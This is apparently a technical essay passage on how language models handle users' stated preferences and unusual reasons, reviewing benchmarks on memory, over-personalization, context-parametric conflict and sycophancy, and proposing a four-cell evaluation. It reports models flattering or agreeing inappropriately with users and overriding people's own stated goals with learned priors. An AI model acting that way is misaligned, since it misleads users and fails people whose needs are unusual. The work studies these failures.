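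Joren and colleagues found that models were more likely to answer when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and on 52% with it. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this drop is intended, since the text often contained the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the text didn't contain enough information to answer.

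However, abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would be too cautious, because the models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly, sometimes from pretrained knowledge and sometimes by a lucky guess between two options. The researchers therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence to decide when it should answer, which raised accuracy on the answered questions by up to 10%. Lucky guesses are less reassuring with goal explanations, because they fail people whose reasons are unusual.

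A model may still answer wrongly when its context contains every fact it needs. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026), researchers gave models only the facts they lacked for each question. On programming and mathematics questions, the facts helped little, and some results were worse than without them. Some models did worse still when the researchers added facts from other questions. So a builder should supply the few facts that affect the decision and, where possible, state what follows from them. A separate problem is that a model may reject a fact it has been given.

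### How a stated preference fades

The simplest kind of memory is the conversation itself. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested how long it works by inserting unrelated conversation between a user's preference and a later request. Their benchmark, PrefEval, pairs 1,000 preferences with requests for which an ordinary answer would probably be wrong. In one example, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans.

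When users had stated their preference outright, the models respected it about 80% of the time if the request followed immediately. After only five turns (a turn is one message and its reply), the rate was below 30%. After ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens, it was below 10% for most models. These are the rates for requests about restaurants while travelling, with and without a sentence reminding the model to consider the user's preferences:

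| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

At ten turns, a reminder was enough to make Gemini follow the preference, so it could still retrieve the preference but hadn't applied it unprompted. At 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, probably because they could no longer retrieve the preference. Only o1-preview, a reasoning model, could still retrieve it.

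The researchers also found that adding other preferences to the conversation, even unrelated ones, made the models follow the original one more often. They suspect the added preferences draw the models' attention to preferences in general.

These models date from 2024, but the problem persists. Guo and colleagues, whose RealPref tests included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that scores fell as the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. Scores fell further when the researchers kept the length at 142,000 tokens but moved most of the unrelated conversation to the end, putting the preference further from the question. In the longest histories, retrieving the five most similar passages worked better than a reminder.

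The system can get around this by writing down "dislikes jazz" once and including the note with later requests, however long ago the user said it. But notes go out of date. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests this with conversations in which an event implies a new preference before the user states it. For example, one snowy morning may change Alice's preference without her telling her assistant.

A note that includes the reason is easier to keep current. Suppose the assistant has stored "wake Alice when it snows, because she has never seen snow". A later message about her first snowball fight is then a good reason to ask whether she still wants to be woken. Without the reason, nothing in the note would suggest that the request will expire. Similarly, "keeps Thursday evenings free" looks like a permanent habit unless the note also mentions Mira's visit.

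### Using a preference where it doesn't belong

Models also apply stored preferences to unrelated requests. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. The system retrieves the preference because it is also about audio, and the assistant recommends fast tracks.

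Feng and colleagues asked people and four models to decide whether a stored preference should be ignored, support the answer or determine it. When the preference was irrelevant, people ignored it 86% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 did so 38% of the time, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and Qwen2.5-7B 6%, although the models had been instructed to judge whether each preference applied.

Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, tested newer models on 1,227 pairs of situations. Within a pair, the stored preference and the request stay the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one of the two situations. The models first chose among four ready-made replies, then wrote their own answers. These are the results for four of the eight models:

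| Model | Chose suitable replies in both situations | Used the preference in both written answers | Wrote suitable answers in both situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

In one situation, a user who drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee is at a market counter with just enough credit for coffee from the urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the ready-made reply that recommended the urn, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

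Lu and colleagues counted that answer as a failure, but some people who drink only hand-poured coffee would agree with it. They also left out pairs in which the model offered both a personal and a general suggestion, which some users might have found helpful. One language model wrote the situations, and another judged the answers. These debatable choices affect the exact percentages, but they can hardly account for rates as low as 3.6% to 18.3%. A stricter instruction raised GPT-6 Astra's rate of suitable pairs from 17.9% to 26.8%, so most pairs still failed.

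Filtering the notes by topic doesn't solve the problem. When Lu and colleagues gave a classifier only the preference and the request, it marked the preference for use in both situations in 99.4% of pairs. The coffee preference is relevant to a question about coffee, but the credit on the wristband makes it unsuitable.

Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, help explain why models choose better than they write. In a test of whether a user's preferences suit formal messages, Gemma 4 31B correctly ruled out 99% of the unsuitable ones when it only had to decide which to apply. When it had to write the message, the same preferences leaked into its text, with a leakage score of 9.44 out of 10. Adding an instruction to answer afterwards was enough to make the models more likely to apply preferences, although their ability to tell suitable from unsuitable ones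 hardly changed.

This suggests having the model decide in a separate request, then putting its decisions into the prompt for the message. When Jang and colleagues did this, Gemma's leakage score fell from 9.44 to 1.06. On explicit preferences from Feng and colleagues' benchmark, it fell only from 8.30 to 5.23, so a separate decision helps but isn't always enough.

Feng and colleagues instead have the model consider why the user phrased the request as they did:

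P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) × P(intent | memory)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stored preference makes the assistant 70% confident that the user wants rhythmic music and 30% confident that they want something calm. Someone who wanted rhythmic music would rarely ask for help sleeping, say with probability 0.01, while someone who wanted calm music might do so with probability 0.5. Multiplying each confidence by the matching probability gives 0.007 and 0.15, so the chance that the user wants rhythmic music drops to 0.007 out of 0.157, or about 4%. The researchers report that a method based on this idea fixed nearly 80% of the bad cases they had collected from a large commercial assistant.

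Besides prompting unnecessary personal references, stored information can narrow a model's suggestions and make it agree too readily with the user. When Wang and colleagues gave 13 models user profiles and retrieved memories, the models' scores worsened by an average of 45.9% for irrelevant personal references, 41.7% for narrowed suggestions and 61.7% for excessive agreement. Narrowed suggestions are a particular problem for someone with an unusual reason, because the assistant may leave out the option that suits them.

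### Why a few new facts are hard to teach

Further training, or fine-tuning, can teach a model to repeat a new fact without making it able to use that fact, though it does seem to avoid crowded prompts and misused notes. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) notes that, in earlier studies, models trained further on plain documents struggled to absorb sparse or recent facts. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means putting retrieved text into the context.) A model trained on questions and answers instead may score better only because it has learned the format of the answers.

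*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns which country Sydney is in but can't reliably name the capital of the country where Sydney is. A language model processes text in a series of layers. To answer the question about the capital, it has to identify the country early enough for later layers to look up the capital. Fine-tuning can store the fact in a place where the model can recite it but can't use it for this intermediate step.

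More training sometimes moves the fact into the middle layers, and the model then begins to use it in reasoning, but sometimes this never happens. Once the model recites the fact correctly, it makes almost no errors on the training examples, so training hardly changes its weights further. The researchers got better results with a training method that aligns the two sets of layers.

A model trained on the ruling in the supplier example might therefore still accept it only in words, so training a model on a fact instead of putting it in the context doesn't necessarily correct that mistake.

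*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compared the two routes by giving models the same information either in context or through fine-tuning, using material they could not have learned in pretraining. Overall, the models drew conclusions more flexibly from information in their context than from information learned through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning improved when the researchers had a model draw inferences from the information in its context and added those inferences to the training data. For the ruling, the added examples might include "Supplier C's clause is also invalid" and "Count compensation under this wording as zero".

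Another approach is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts to answer. When a fact is completely new to the model, every attempt may fail, leaving nothing to reward. Hou and An (2026), in *From Memorization to Absorption*, solve this by including a correct answer among the model's own attempts. They report that this worked much better than ordinary fine-tuning on questions that required combining documents or drawing inferences, and just as well on simple recall.

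None of this work tried to teach a model one fact about one person. Training is better suited to teaching a general skill. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Mistral 7B, to follow preferences in 80% of PrefEval's topics. It then followed preferences in the remaining topics better than it had with retrieval or a reminder. The preferences still came from the conversation, and the model had learned to use them.

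### Whether models must keep learning in their weights

Zhao and colleagues favour a single model that adapts to each user during the conversation, because building a separate model for each of millions of users would not scale. Hou and An consider it essential to keep adding knowledge to the weights, because the world changes quickly. Both may be right, since Zhao and colleagues discuss personal preferences and Hou and An discuss facts that many users need.

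The comparison of context with fine-tuning favors supplying knowledge in context, and so does the ease of correcting a note. The limits of context are part of the reason to store knowledge in the weights instead. Models lose track of preferences in long conversations, and a large archive may not fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can read at once. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* adds that a model could, in principle, use knowledge in its weights in all the reasoning it can already do, though the paper's own experiments show that this often fails.

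*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) derives mathematical conditions under which learning from context must outperform fine-tuning, and vice versa. The gain from context is at most the information in the examples that fit in the context window. The gain from fine-tuning is at most the information in all the examples or the amount the change to the weights can store, whichever is less. Both limits also include the same allowance for correcting the model's prior, which the following example leaves out.

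Suppose a violin workshop's repair records contain 10 units of information about what the restorer will decide next, and the part that fits in the model's context window contains 6. If the model gains 5 units from reading that part, and the developer fine-tunes a small add-on that can store only 4, reading provides more information than fine-tuning, however many records the developer trains on. If the add-on can store 20 units, fine-tuning can provide up to 10. It is then certain to provide more than reading if the model gains more than 6 units from it.

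If all the records fit in the context window, fine-tuning can do better than supplying them there only to the extent that the model uses them poorly. A builder can test for this by comparing a fine-tuned model with the original model given the complete records in context. If the fine-tuned model makes better decisions, the original isn't making full use of the records, and a better prompt may close some of the gap.

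The analysis assumes that the examples and the new question are independent samples of the same task. Hundreds of similar repairs nearly meet this assumption, but a commuter's one remark about a steep lane doesn't, because there are no further examples to train on. The remark also fits easily in a note.

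## Keeping an unusual reason from being overridden

Even if a note shows the model the commuter's remark about her steep lane every time it snows, the model may still treat her like someone whose road a plough reaches. More knowledge doesn't prevent this override, because the model already has the fact it needs.

### How a prior can outweigh a statement

Suppose someone tells an assistant, "Wake me at 5 pm, because I work nights." Of every 100 people who want an alarm at five o'clock, 99 want it in the morning, so the prior odds against the afternoon are 99 to 1. How far the message should change those odds depends on how often people say something they don't mean.

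If the assistant assumes that people misstate what they want 5% of the time, it won't believe her. Out of 10,000 people, 100 want the afternoon, and 95 of them say so. The other 9,900 want the morning, but 495 of them ask for the afternoon by mistake. Only 95 of the 590 afternoon requests, about 16%, are genuine, so the assistant sets the alarm for 5 am. If it instead assumes that people misstate what they want 0.1% of the time, about 100 afternoon requests are genuine and about ten are mistakes, so it is 91% confident that she wants the afternoon.

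In general, if π is the prior probability of the unusual goal and e is the rate of misstatement:

P(unusual goal | statement) = π(1 − e) / (π(1 − e) + (1 − π)e)

The result is above 50% exactly when π is greater than e, so the assistant should believe the statement if the goal is more common than the mistake.

Either rate could be right, depending on the message. Someone who types only "wake me at 5 pm" may have hit the wrong key, and 5% might be a fair estimate of that chance. But hardly anyone who wanted to get up at dawn would add "because I work nights", since that would take two mistakes that happen to fit together. A model that assigns the same chance of error to both messages fails to use the evidence in the reason.

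The prior odds of 99 to 1 against the afternoon are also too high for this message. They describe everyone who wants an alarm at five, but people who want the usual thing seldom explain why. Suppose half of those who want the afternoon give a reason, and only one in 50 of those who want the morning does. Among people who give a reason, the odds are about 4 to 1. Even if 5% of them misstate what they want, the assistant should be about 83% confident that the user wants the afternoon.

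An assistant that is still unsure can ask, "Five in the afternoon?" If it starts out 16% confident that this is the right time and assumes another 5% chance of a mistake in the reply, independent of the first, a yes raises its confidence to about 78%.

Like the earlier formula, this is a standard for comparison. Saying that a model assumes a 5% rate of misstatement means only that it behaves like a listener who assumes that rate.

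### Texts that contradict what a model has learned

Researchers have mostly studied this kind of conflict with facts instead of goals. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 450 factual questions, mainly about films and other creative works, and paired each question with a false sentence, such as one that named the wrong director. In one condition, the model received the sentence and the question together. In another, it first answered unaided, and the next message presented the false sentence as coming from a new source that disagreed.

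The table shows how often the models adopted the false answer. The last two columns cover the bottom and top thirds of the questions, ranked by their subjects' Wikipedia page views.

| Model | Sentence shown at once | After the model had answered | After answering: obscure subjects | After answering: famous subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
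| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% |

Four of the models kept their own answers much more often after giving them, especially when the subject was famous. Gemini hardly changed. DeepSeek's large drop is partly due to the quarter of its replies that gave neither answer.

One independent researcher conducted the study. Besides differing in order, only the second of its two conditions told the model that a source disagreed, which may have made the model more careful. A third condition reported the model's earlier answer in a single message ("You said...") instead of showing it as the model's own turn. Claude followed the false sentence 94.2% of the time in this condition, and GPT-5.5 followed it 98.2% of the time.

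These results are only indirect evidence about goals. A film's director doesn't depend on who is asking, so a sentence that names someone else must be wrong, and a model that resists it is usually right. In the condition that reported its earlier answer, Llama followed the false sentence for 83% of the questions it had got wrong but only 57% of those it had got right, so its resistance mostly protected correct answers. People's goals differ, however, so "most people want to wake in the morning" and "this person wants to wake in the afternoon" can both be true. A model that resists the second statement because it has learned the first is wrongly applying a fact about most people to everyone.

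A factual test also ends when the model names a director, but an assistant that sets the alarm for 5 pm may still make a mistake later, such as booking a delivery for noon, when the person is asleep.

Tests with invented contradictions may exaggerate how often models reject what they read. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that models do this less often with real retrieved documents. She also found that context changed models' answers less easily for facts that vary over time or between viewpoints than for facts that never change. People's reasons vary widely, so context may also change models' answers about them less easily, although her tests didn't include reasons.

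### Preferences against customs

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces a more direct test, PACT, which sets a person's preference against a local custom. In one example, a guest at a meal in India would like to start while the food is hot, but guests there often wait for the host. The model must choose whether the guest follows the custom or the preference.

The researchers took customs from two existing datasets, which cover 75 and 149 countries, and had GPT-4o write a plausible preference that conflicted with each. They then varied the age, gender and country of the two people in the scene, which produced 318,720 versions. They also varied whether only the guest, only the host, or both wanted to depart from the custom.

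The table shows how often six models chose the preference, first with no special instruction and then when told to balance cultural norms and personal preferences:

| Model | No instruction | Told to balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 35.8% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 16.0% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 13.6% | 12.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0% | 0.8% |

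The exact rates depend heavily on the set-up. Llama's rose above 70% in another of the paper's comparisons, and DeepSeek's was only 2% on one of the two datasets. The safer conclusion is that models differ a great deal and that Mistral nearly always followed custom.

The models allowed weak and strong preferences at nearly the same rate. On average they allowed 24.4% of minor ones, such as using whichever hand is free, and 23.5% of those involving things like health, diet, safety or privacy. One would expect someone's diet to count for more than their convenience, but the researchers sorted the preferences by keyword, a rough method. They also suggest that strong preferences may come up more often where the custom is also more binding.

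Borah and colleagues caution that neither choice is always right. A guest who starts early may offend the host, and one who waits may end up with cold food. People also side with custom most of the time. The researchers asked 200 people in five countries what they would do in such situations, and the share of cases in which they chose the preference ranged from 23% in the United States to 42% in Brazil. A low rate in the table is therefore not a failure in itself. But the models were poor at identifying where people disagree, since the highest correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's was only 0.24.

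The researchers also tested larger versions of five of the models, with 24 to 70 billion weights. When both people in the scene preferred to depart from the custom, these models still chose the custom about 74% of the time. This result is harder to defend because, although other guests might mind the departure, nobody mentioned in the scene wanted the custom followed.

PACT doesn't test whether a model believes a reason. The model may accept that the guest wants hot food and still give good manners more weight, in which case the result for the guest is the same as if the model hadn't believed the reason.

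### What happens inside the model

Part of the explanation is how a model selects between copying from its context and recalling what it learned. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) prompted models of up to eight billion weights with text such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They recorded whether each model copied "Italy", recalled "France" or continued with something else.

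Entropy neurons are a few units in a language model's last layer that change how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words, but have little effect on which words rank highest. In the small model Phi-1.5, the researchers chose 12 of these neurons and replaced each one's activity with its average, which in effect switches them off.

With its entropy neurons turned off, Phi-1.5 switched to the answer in the context on 0.4% of the prompts where it had recalled its own answer, and on 2.5% of those where it had given neither answer. Turning off randomly chosen neurons instead produced switches on 0.2% and 0.3%. Entropy neurons therefore seem to hold back copying, but they account for only a small part of the choice between the two answers. The effect was somewhat larger in Llama 3 8B, which switched on 6.2% of the prompts where it had given neither answer, and less distinct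 from chance in two other models.

The model's attention heads, which move information from one part of a text to another, are also involved. According to research summarised by Jeripity Venkata, some heads mainly bring in recalled facts and others mainly bring in the context. Models can also rely too much on the context. In another experiment he describes, models dropped an answer they had learned in more than 60% of cases when they were given an unrelated passage.

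Later training also shifts the balance. Borah and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Llama and Qwen became more likely to allow preferences, while Mistral and DeepSeek became less likely to. The researchers suggest that training for helpfulness may favour the user's wishes and training for appropriateness may favour custom, but the models' developers haven't published enough about their training data to confirm this.

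None of these experiments tested reasons for goals. A model only has to copy one word to continue the sentence about Paris. Stronger copying alone wouldn't be enough to help the night worker, because the model has to work out what her hours mean for meals, deliveries and phone calls.

### Remedies

Augenstein describes a comparison of techniques for making models use their context, from simple prompts to changes in a model's internal activity. None was clearly best, so the remedies below are worth testing on the specific system before anyone relies on them.

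The easiest way is to give the model the reason before it has proposed anything. Suppose the assistant has already replied, "Alarm set for 5 am." If the user then explains that she works nights, the model may give her correction less weight because its own reply is already in the conversation. A builder can instead start a new request that includes her reason and leaves out the old reply. The results for Claude and GPT-5.5 support this, since both deferred to the text more when their earlier answer wasn't in the conversation as their own turn. For Gemini, it would probably make little difference.

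A builder can also tell the model which source to follow. Jeripity Venkata tested this on 100 of the factual questions. When told to use only the document, all five models adopted the false answer every time. When told to use their own knowledge and not the document, GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini adopted it only 6% to 12% of the time, Llama 51% and DeepSeek 71%. Changing this instruction had a larger effect than any other change in the study.

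In PACT, by contrast, the instruction to balance customs and preferences changed most models' choices by only about one percentage point. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, but the difference in results makes sense. An instruction to balance both lets the model keep weighing them as before, while an instruction to use only the document tells it which source to follow.

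However, "use only what the user says" would be too broad for an assistant, because the assistant would also accept the user's mistakes about glue or the law. A narrower instruction might be: "Go by this person's own words about what they want and why, even if what they say is unusual. For everything else, use what you know and can look up."

Some common safety advice could make a model more likely to override an unusual reason. Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check claims from unverified sources against their own knowledge, as a partial protection against misinformation. But a user's account of her working hours is also an unverified claim, and it may conflict with the model's knowledge that people sleep at night. A builder who adds such an instruction should exempt what people say about their own wishes and routines.

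Another remedy is to restate the reason as a rule, as in the instruction to count late-delivery compensation as zero. For the night worker, the rule might be "She sleeps from 8 am to 4.30 pm, so arrange nothing for those hours unless she asks." With a rule, the model has fewer inferences to make that its prior could affect. The evidence for this remedy is indirect, because the earlier experiments on supplied facts didn't compare a reason with a rule.

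As with other notes, the system should store the reason with the rule, so that the rule can be revised if she moves to day shifts. The model that writes the rule may also substitute a more common reason, such as that she sleeps badly. Showing her the rule once would let her catch the mistake.

### Training a model to recall less

A more drastic approach is to train a model that has few facts to recall. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places and organisations in the training text with placeholders such as PERSON184. Each name kept the same placeholder throughout a document, so the model could still follow who did what, but it couldn't link facts to names across documents. In use, a program replaces the names in the question and any supplied text, then restores them in the answer.

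The researchers trained pairs of small models that differed only in whether the text had names. These are results for a pair with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 20 billion tokens:

| Test | Ordinary model | Model trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts with no text supplied (LAMA) | 33.8% | 3.7% |
| The same test with text supplied | 38.9% | 45.6% |
| Answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 49.8% | 56.7% |
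| Commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 43.1% | 48.3% |

The models trained without names lost almost all their recall and made better use of the text. They also more often declined to answer when working from retrieved passages. In the supplier example, such a model would be less likely to confuse last month's ruling with an older one it had learned about under the same court's name.

The training would do much less for the night worker, because it removes facts attached to names, and the prior that people sleep at night isn't attached to a name. The last row of the table suggests that such general patterns survive. Mira's name would become a placeholder, but the model had no information about her anyway, and it would still predict that people want to see their visitors.

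Removing those patterns as well would keep the model from understanding the explanations. A model needs to know that people usually sleep at night to see why "I work nights" is a reason for a late alarm. This knowledge is both the background theory that makes an explanation intelligible and the prior that may override it. The builder therefore has to change when the model relies on that knowledge.

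The researchers tested no models with more than three billion weights and had to train each one further for every test, so it is also unclear whether the method would suit a general assistant.

### The case for believing people, and its limits

One reason to defer to people is that they know a lot about themselves. The night worker knows her shifts, and the assistant has no better source. Unusual reasons are also often true, and a system that overrides them fails the same people repeatedly, as with the shared desks.

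But people make mistakes, including about themselves. Someone may ask for a 5 am alarm every day "because I'm a morning person" and then switch it off each time. People also lie. A stranger trying to get into a block of flats can tell its entry system, "Open the door, because I've lost my key", and most people who say this will be telling the truth.

A model that accepts whatever it hears also becomes sycophantic, meaning it agrees with or flatters people when it should correct them. According to *SpecEval* (2025), an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although OpenAI's guidelines prohibit this. OpenAI said that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed.

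Those guidelines form the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for how models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts and respect users' freedom. OpenAI wants its models to understand the user's goals and clarify assumptions, but also to give critical feedback when appropriate. The commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec* notes that the first version, from 2024, already told models to assume the best intentions and ask clarifying questions when necessary. These principles support believing the night worker and questioning the stranger at the door, but they provide no test for telling such cases apart.

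### How personal information increases sycophancy

Deference and sycophancy are easier to tell apart if agreement doesn't automatically count as a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counted only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected or qualified. It gave a separate label to personal experiences that nobody else can verify, instead of treating them as true or false.

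They wrote 3,298 messages designed to invite such agreement, each based on an invented user, and gave them to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase.

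This makes unusual reasons harder to protect, because placing a note about the person close to the request also helps prevent a reason from being overlooked. The increase was only 2.4 to 3.5 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the message, but that separation also makes a reason easier to overlook. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for factual correction. An assistant could use the note about night work when it sets an alarm and omit it when it checks whether a product is safe.

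In another experiment, the researchers trained a small model with rewards from an automated judge. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness, and had a language model write two sets of marking criteria for each, one that rewarded the value and one that rewarded its opposite. The small model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies after training on the criteria that rewarded the values, compared with 36.9% after training on those that rewarded their opposites. The criteria for "user-centricity" rewarded replies that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation".

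The word "situation" makes that phrase too broad as advice for protecting unusual reasons. It covers what a person wants, but also whether their landlord is breaking the law and whether a lump is harmless. A model that defers to the person on all of these will sometimes agree with a dangerous mistake. The three-point difference is small, and it comes from one small model and values chosen to produce an effect, so it shows a risk but not how large that risk is in commercial products.

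### A rule for deciding what to accept

A workable rule is for the assistant to take the person's word if they know better than any source it could check and would bear most of the loss if the statement is false. Otherwise, the assistant should check the statement.

| Statement | Who knows best | Who loses if it is false | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I work nights" | The person | The person | Sets the alarm for 5 pm |
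| "I'd rather not meet Mira" | The person | Mostly the person | Declines the dinner |
| "The office goes by the postmark" | The office | The person | Looks up the current rule |
| "I've lost my key" | The person | The other residents | Asks for proof of identity |
| "I've only had two drinks, so I can drive" | A breath test | Other people on the road | Suggests a taxi |

This mostly separates claims about the person from claims about the world. Grammar isn't a reliable guide, as the last two rows show. Both statements begin with "I", but in one the speaker asks for access to other people's homes, and in the other they make a claim about alcohol and reaction times that they are badly placed to judge.

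The rule also helps explain why the PACT scenarios have no single right answer. The guest knows best whether they want to eat straight away, but the host may be worse off if they do. An assistant advising the guest can mention that guests usually wait and then let this one decide, so it doesn't have to choose between custom and preference.

In terms of the earlier formula, the assistant should assume a very low, but not zero, rate of misstatement for some claims and a realistic rate for others. If the night worker asks for an alarm at a time that doesn't fit her shifts, it is reasonable for the assistant to ask a short question and accept her answer.

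Many explanations mix claims about the user with claims about the world. Suppose a user writes, "Order the thick curtains, because I sleep during the day and they're fireproof." The assistant should accept that she sleeps during the day and check the label to see whether the curtains are fireproof. If they aren't, it should tell her before it orders, because she may want a different pair. But it shouldn't conclude that her whole explanation was wrong and choose the thin curtains most people buy, since she still has to sleep in daylight.

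## Testing a system on reasons it could not have learned in training

An assistant that accepts a dinner the speaker wanted to avoid may have no information about how the speaker feels about Mira, or it may have a note about this and follow the usual reason anyway. Both mistakes look the same on the calendar, but a test can distinguish them by supplying the information about Mira in some runs and withholding it in others.

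### The four-cell test

Each test item has an instruction with its reason, a note that states the missing premise, a new case the instruction doesn't cover, and the person's decision about that case. The person should decide before seeing any system's choice. The ordinary and unusual reasons have to lead to different decisions in the new case, as they do for Wednesday's dinner with Mira.

Half of the items come from people with an ordinary reason and half from people with an unusual one, and both halves should involve similar decisions. The system answers each item twice, in separate conversations, once with the note and once with an irrelevant note of similar length, so that extra text alone can't explain a difference between the answers. The note should give the premise, such as "I'd rather not run into Mira", and not the decision, such as "decline dinners with Mira", which would give the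 answer away.

These results are invented, with 100 items per cell. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

| | Background supplied | Background missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasons | 95% (89–98%) | 85% (77–91%) |
| Unusual reasons | 90% (83–94%) | 30% (22–40%) |

The best and worst cells are 65 points apart. Supplying the background raises the score for unusual reasons from 30% to 90%, so 60 of those points count as ignorance. The other 5 points, the gap between ordinary and unusual reasons when the system has the background for both, are the test's estimate of override.

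The notes also add 10 points for ordinary reasons, so perhaps only 50 of the 60 points are specific to unusual reasons. The remaining 5 points count as override only if the wrong answers are the ones the usual reason would produce. If the system accepts dinners that people wanted to decline, it is probably following its prior, but if it gets the date wrong, the unusual cases may just be harder.

*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) similarly sorts answers by whether they follow the model's training, its context, or neither. It counts a refusal as "neither" or as incorrect. A test of goal explanations should count questions separately, because asking may be the best response when background is missing. Suppose two systems each decide correctly on 30 of 100 unusual items. The first guesses wrongly on the remaining 70, while the second asks about 50 and guesses wrongly on 20. They have the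 same accuracy, but the second does much less harm. The tester can also give the system the person's answer and let it continue, to check whether it asked for the right premise.

If the ordinary and unusual items had identical wording, the two scores without background could add up to at most 100%, as with the two theatres that gave "quiet night" different meanings. Here they add up to 115%, so some of the items must differ in ways that hint at the reason. The tester should find out whether real requests contain the same hints.

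### What 100 items per cell can show

The usual margin of error for the difference between two cells is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n is the number of items in each cell. For scores of 95% and 90%, the margin is 7.3 points, which is larger than the 5-point difference between them.

This formula makes small tests look more precise than they are. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, 95% intervals of this type contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula also gives an interval of zero width to a system that gets everything right. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that gives 96% to 100% for a perfect score on 100 items. The intervals in the table above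 are Wilson intervals, and combining them gives these ranges for the differences:

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual reasons: background supplied or missing | 60 points | 48 to 69 |
| Ordinary reasons: background supplied or missing | 10 points | 2 to 19 |
| Background supplied: ordinary or unusual reasons | 5 points | −3 to 13 |

The test clearly supports the conclusion that missing background causes most of the failures. It gives weaker support for the benefit to ordinary reasons, and it can't establish that the system overrides any unusual reasons. The system may override none of them, or as many as 13 in 100. The builder would need about 430 items per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 95% and 90%.

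These calculations treat the items as independent, but they aren't if ten people supply ten items each. A system that misunderstands someone once will probably do so again. If the correlation between one person's items is 0.3, then 100 such items contain only as much information as about 27 independent ones (100 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)). In simulations with grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian model that included the grouping gave intervals of the right size. Recruiting more people usually helps more than asking each person for more cases.

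### A published test with renamed people and places

The closest published design is *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 161,000 facts from the Wikidata database and had a language model write two versions of more than 6,000 documents, one with real names and one with invented names. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, becomes Caleb Ardent. They then asked 1,200 questions that require combining facts from several documents, with and without access to the documents.

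Without documents, the six models scored around 20 out of 100 with real names and close to zero with invented ones. Allowing a single search raised both scores but widened the gap, by 4.0 points for GPT-5 mini. When the model alternated between searching and reasoning, the gap was 5.2 points smaller than without documents. With all the necessary documents in the context, the models did as well with invented names as with real ones, or better.

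Much of the gap after searching therefore arose because the search found fewer of the right documents when the names were unfamiliar. A builder who assumes that turning on search supplies the background could mistake a failed search for an override. It is better to put the note in the context and test search separately.

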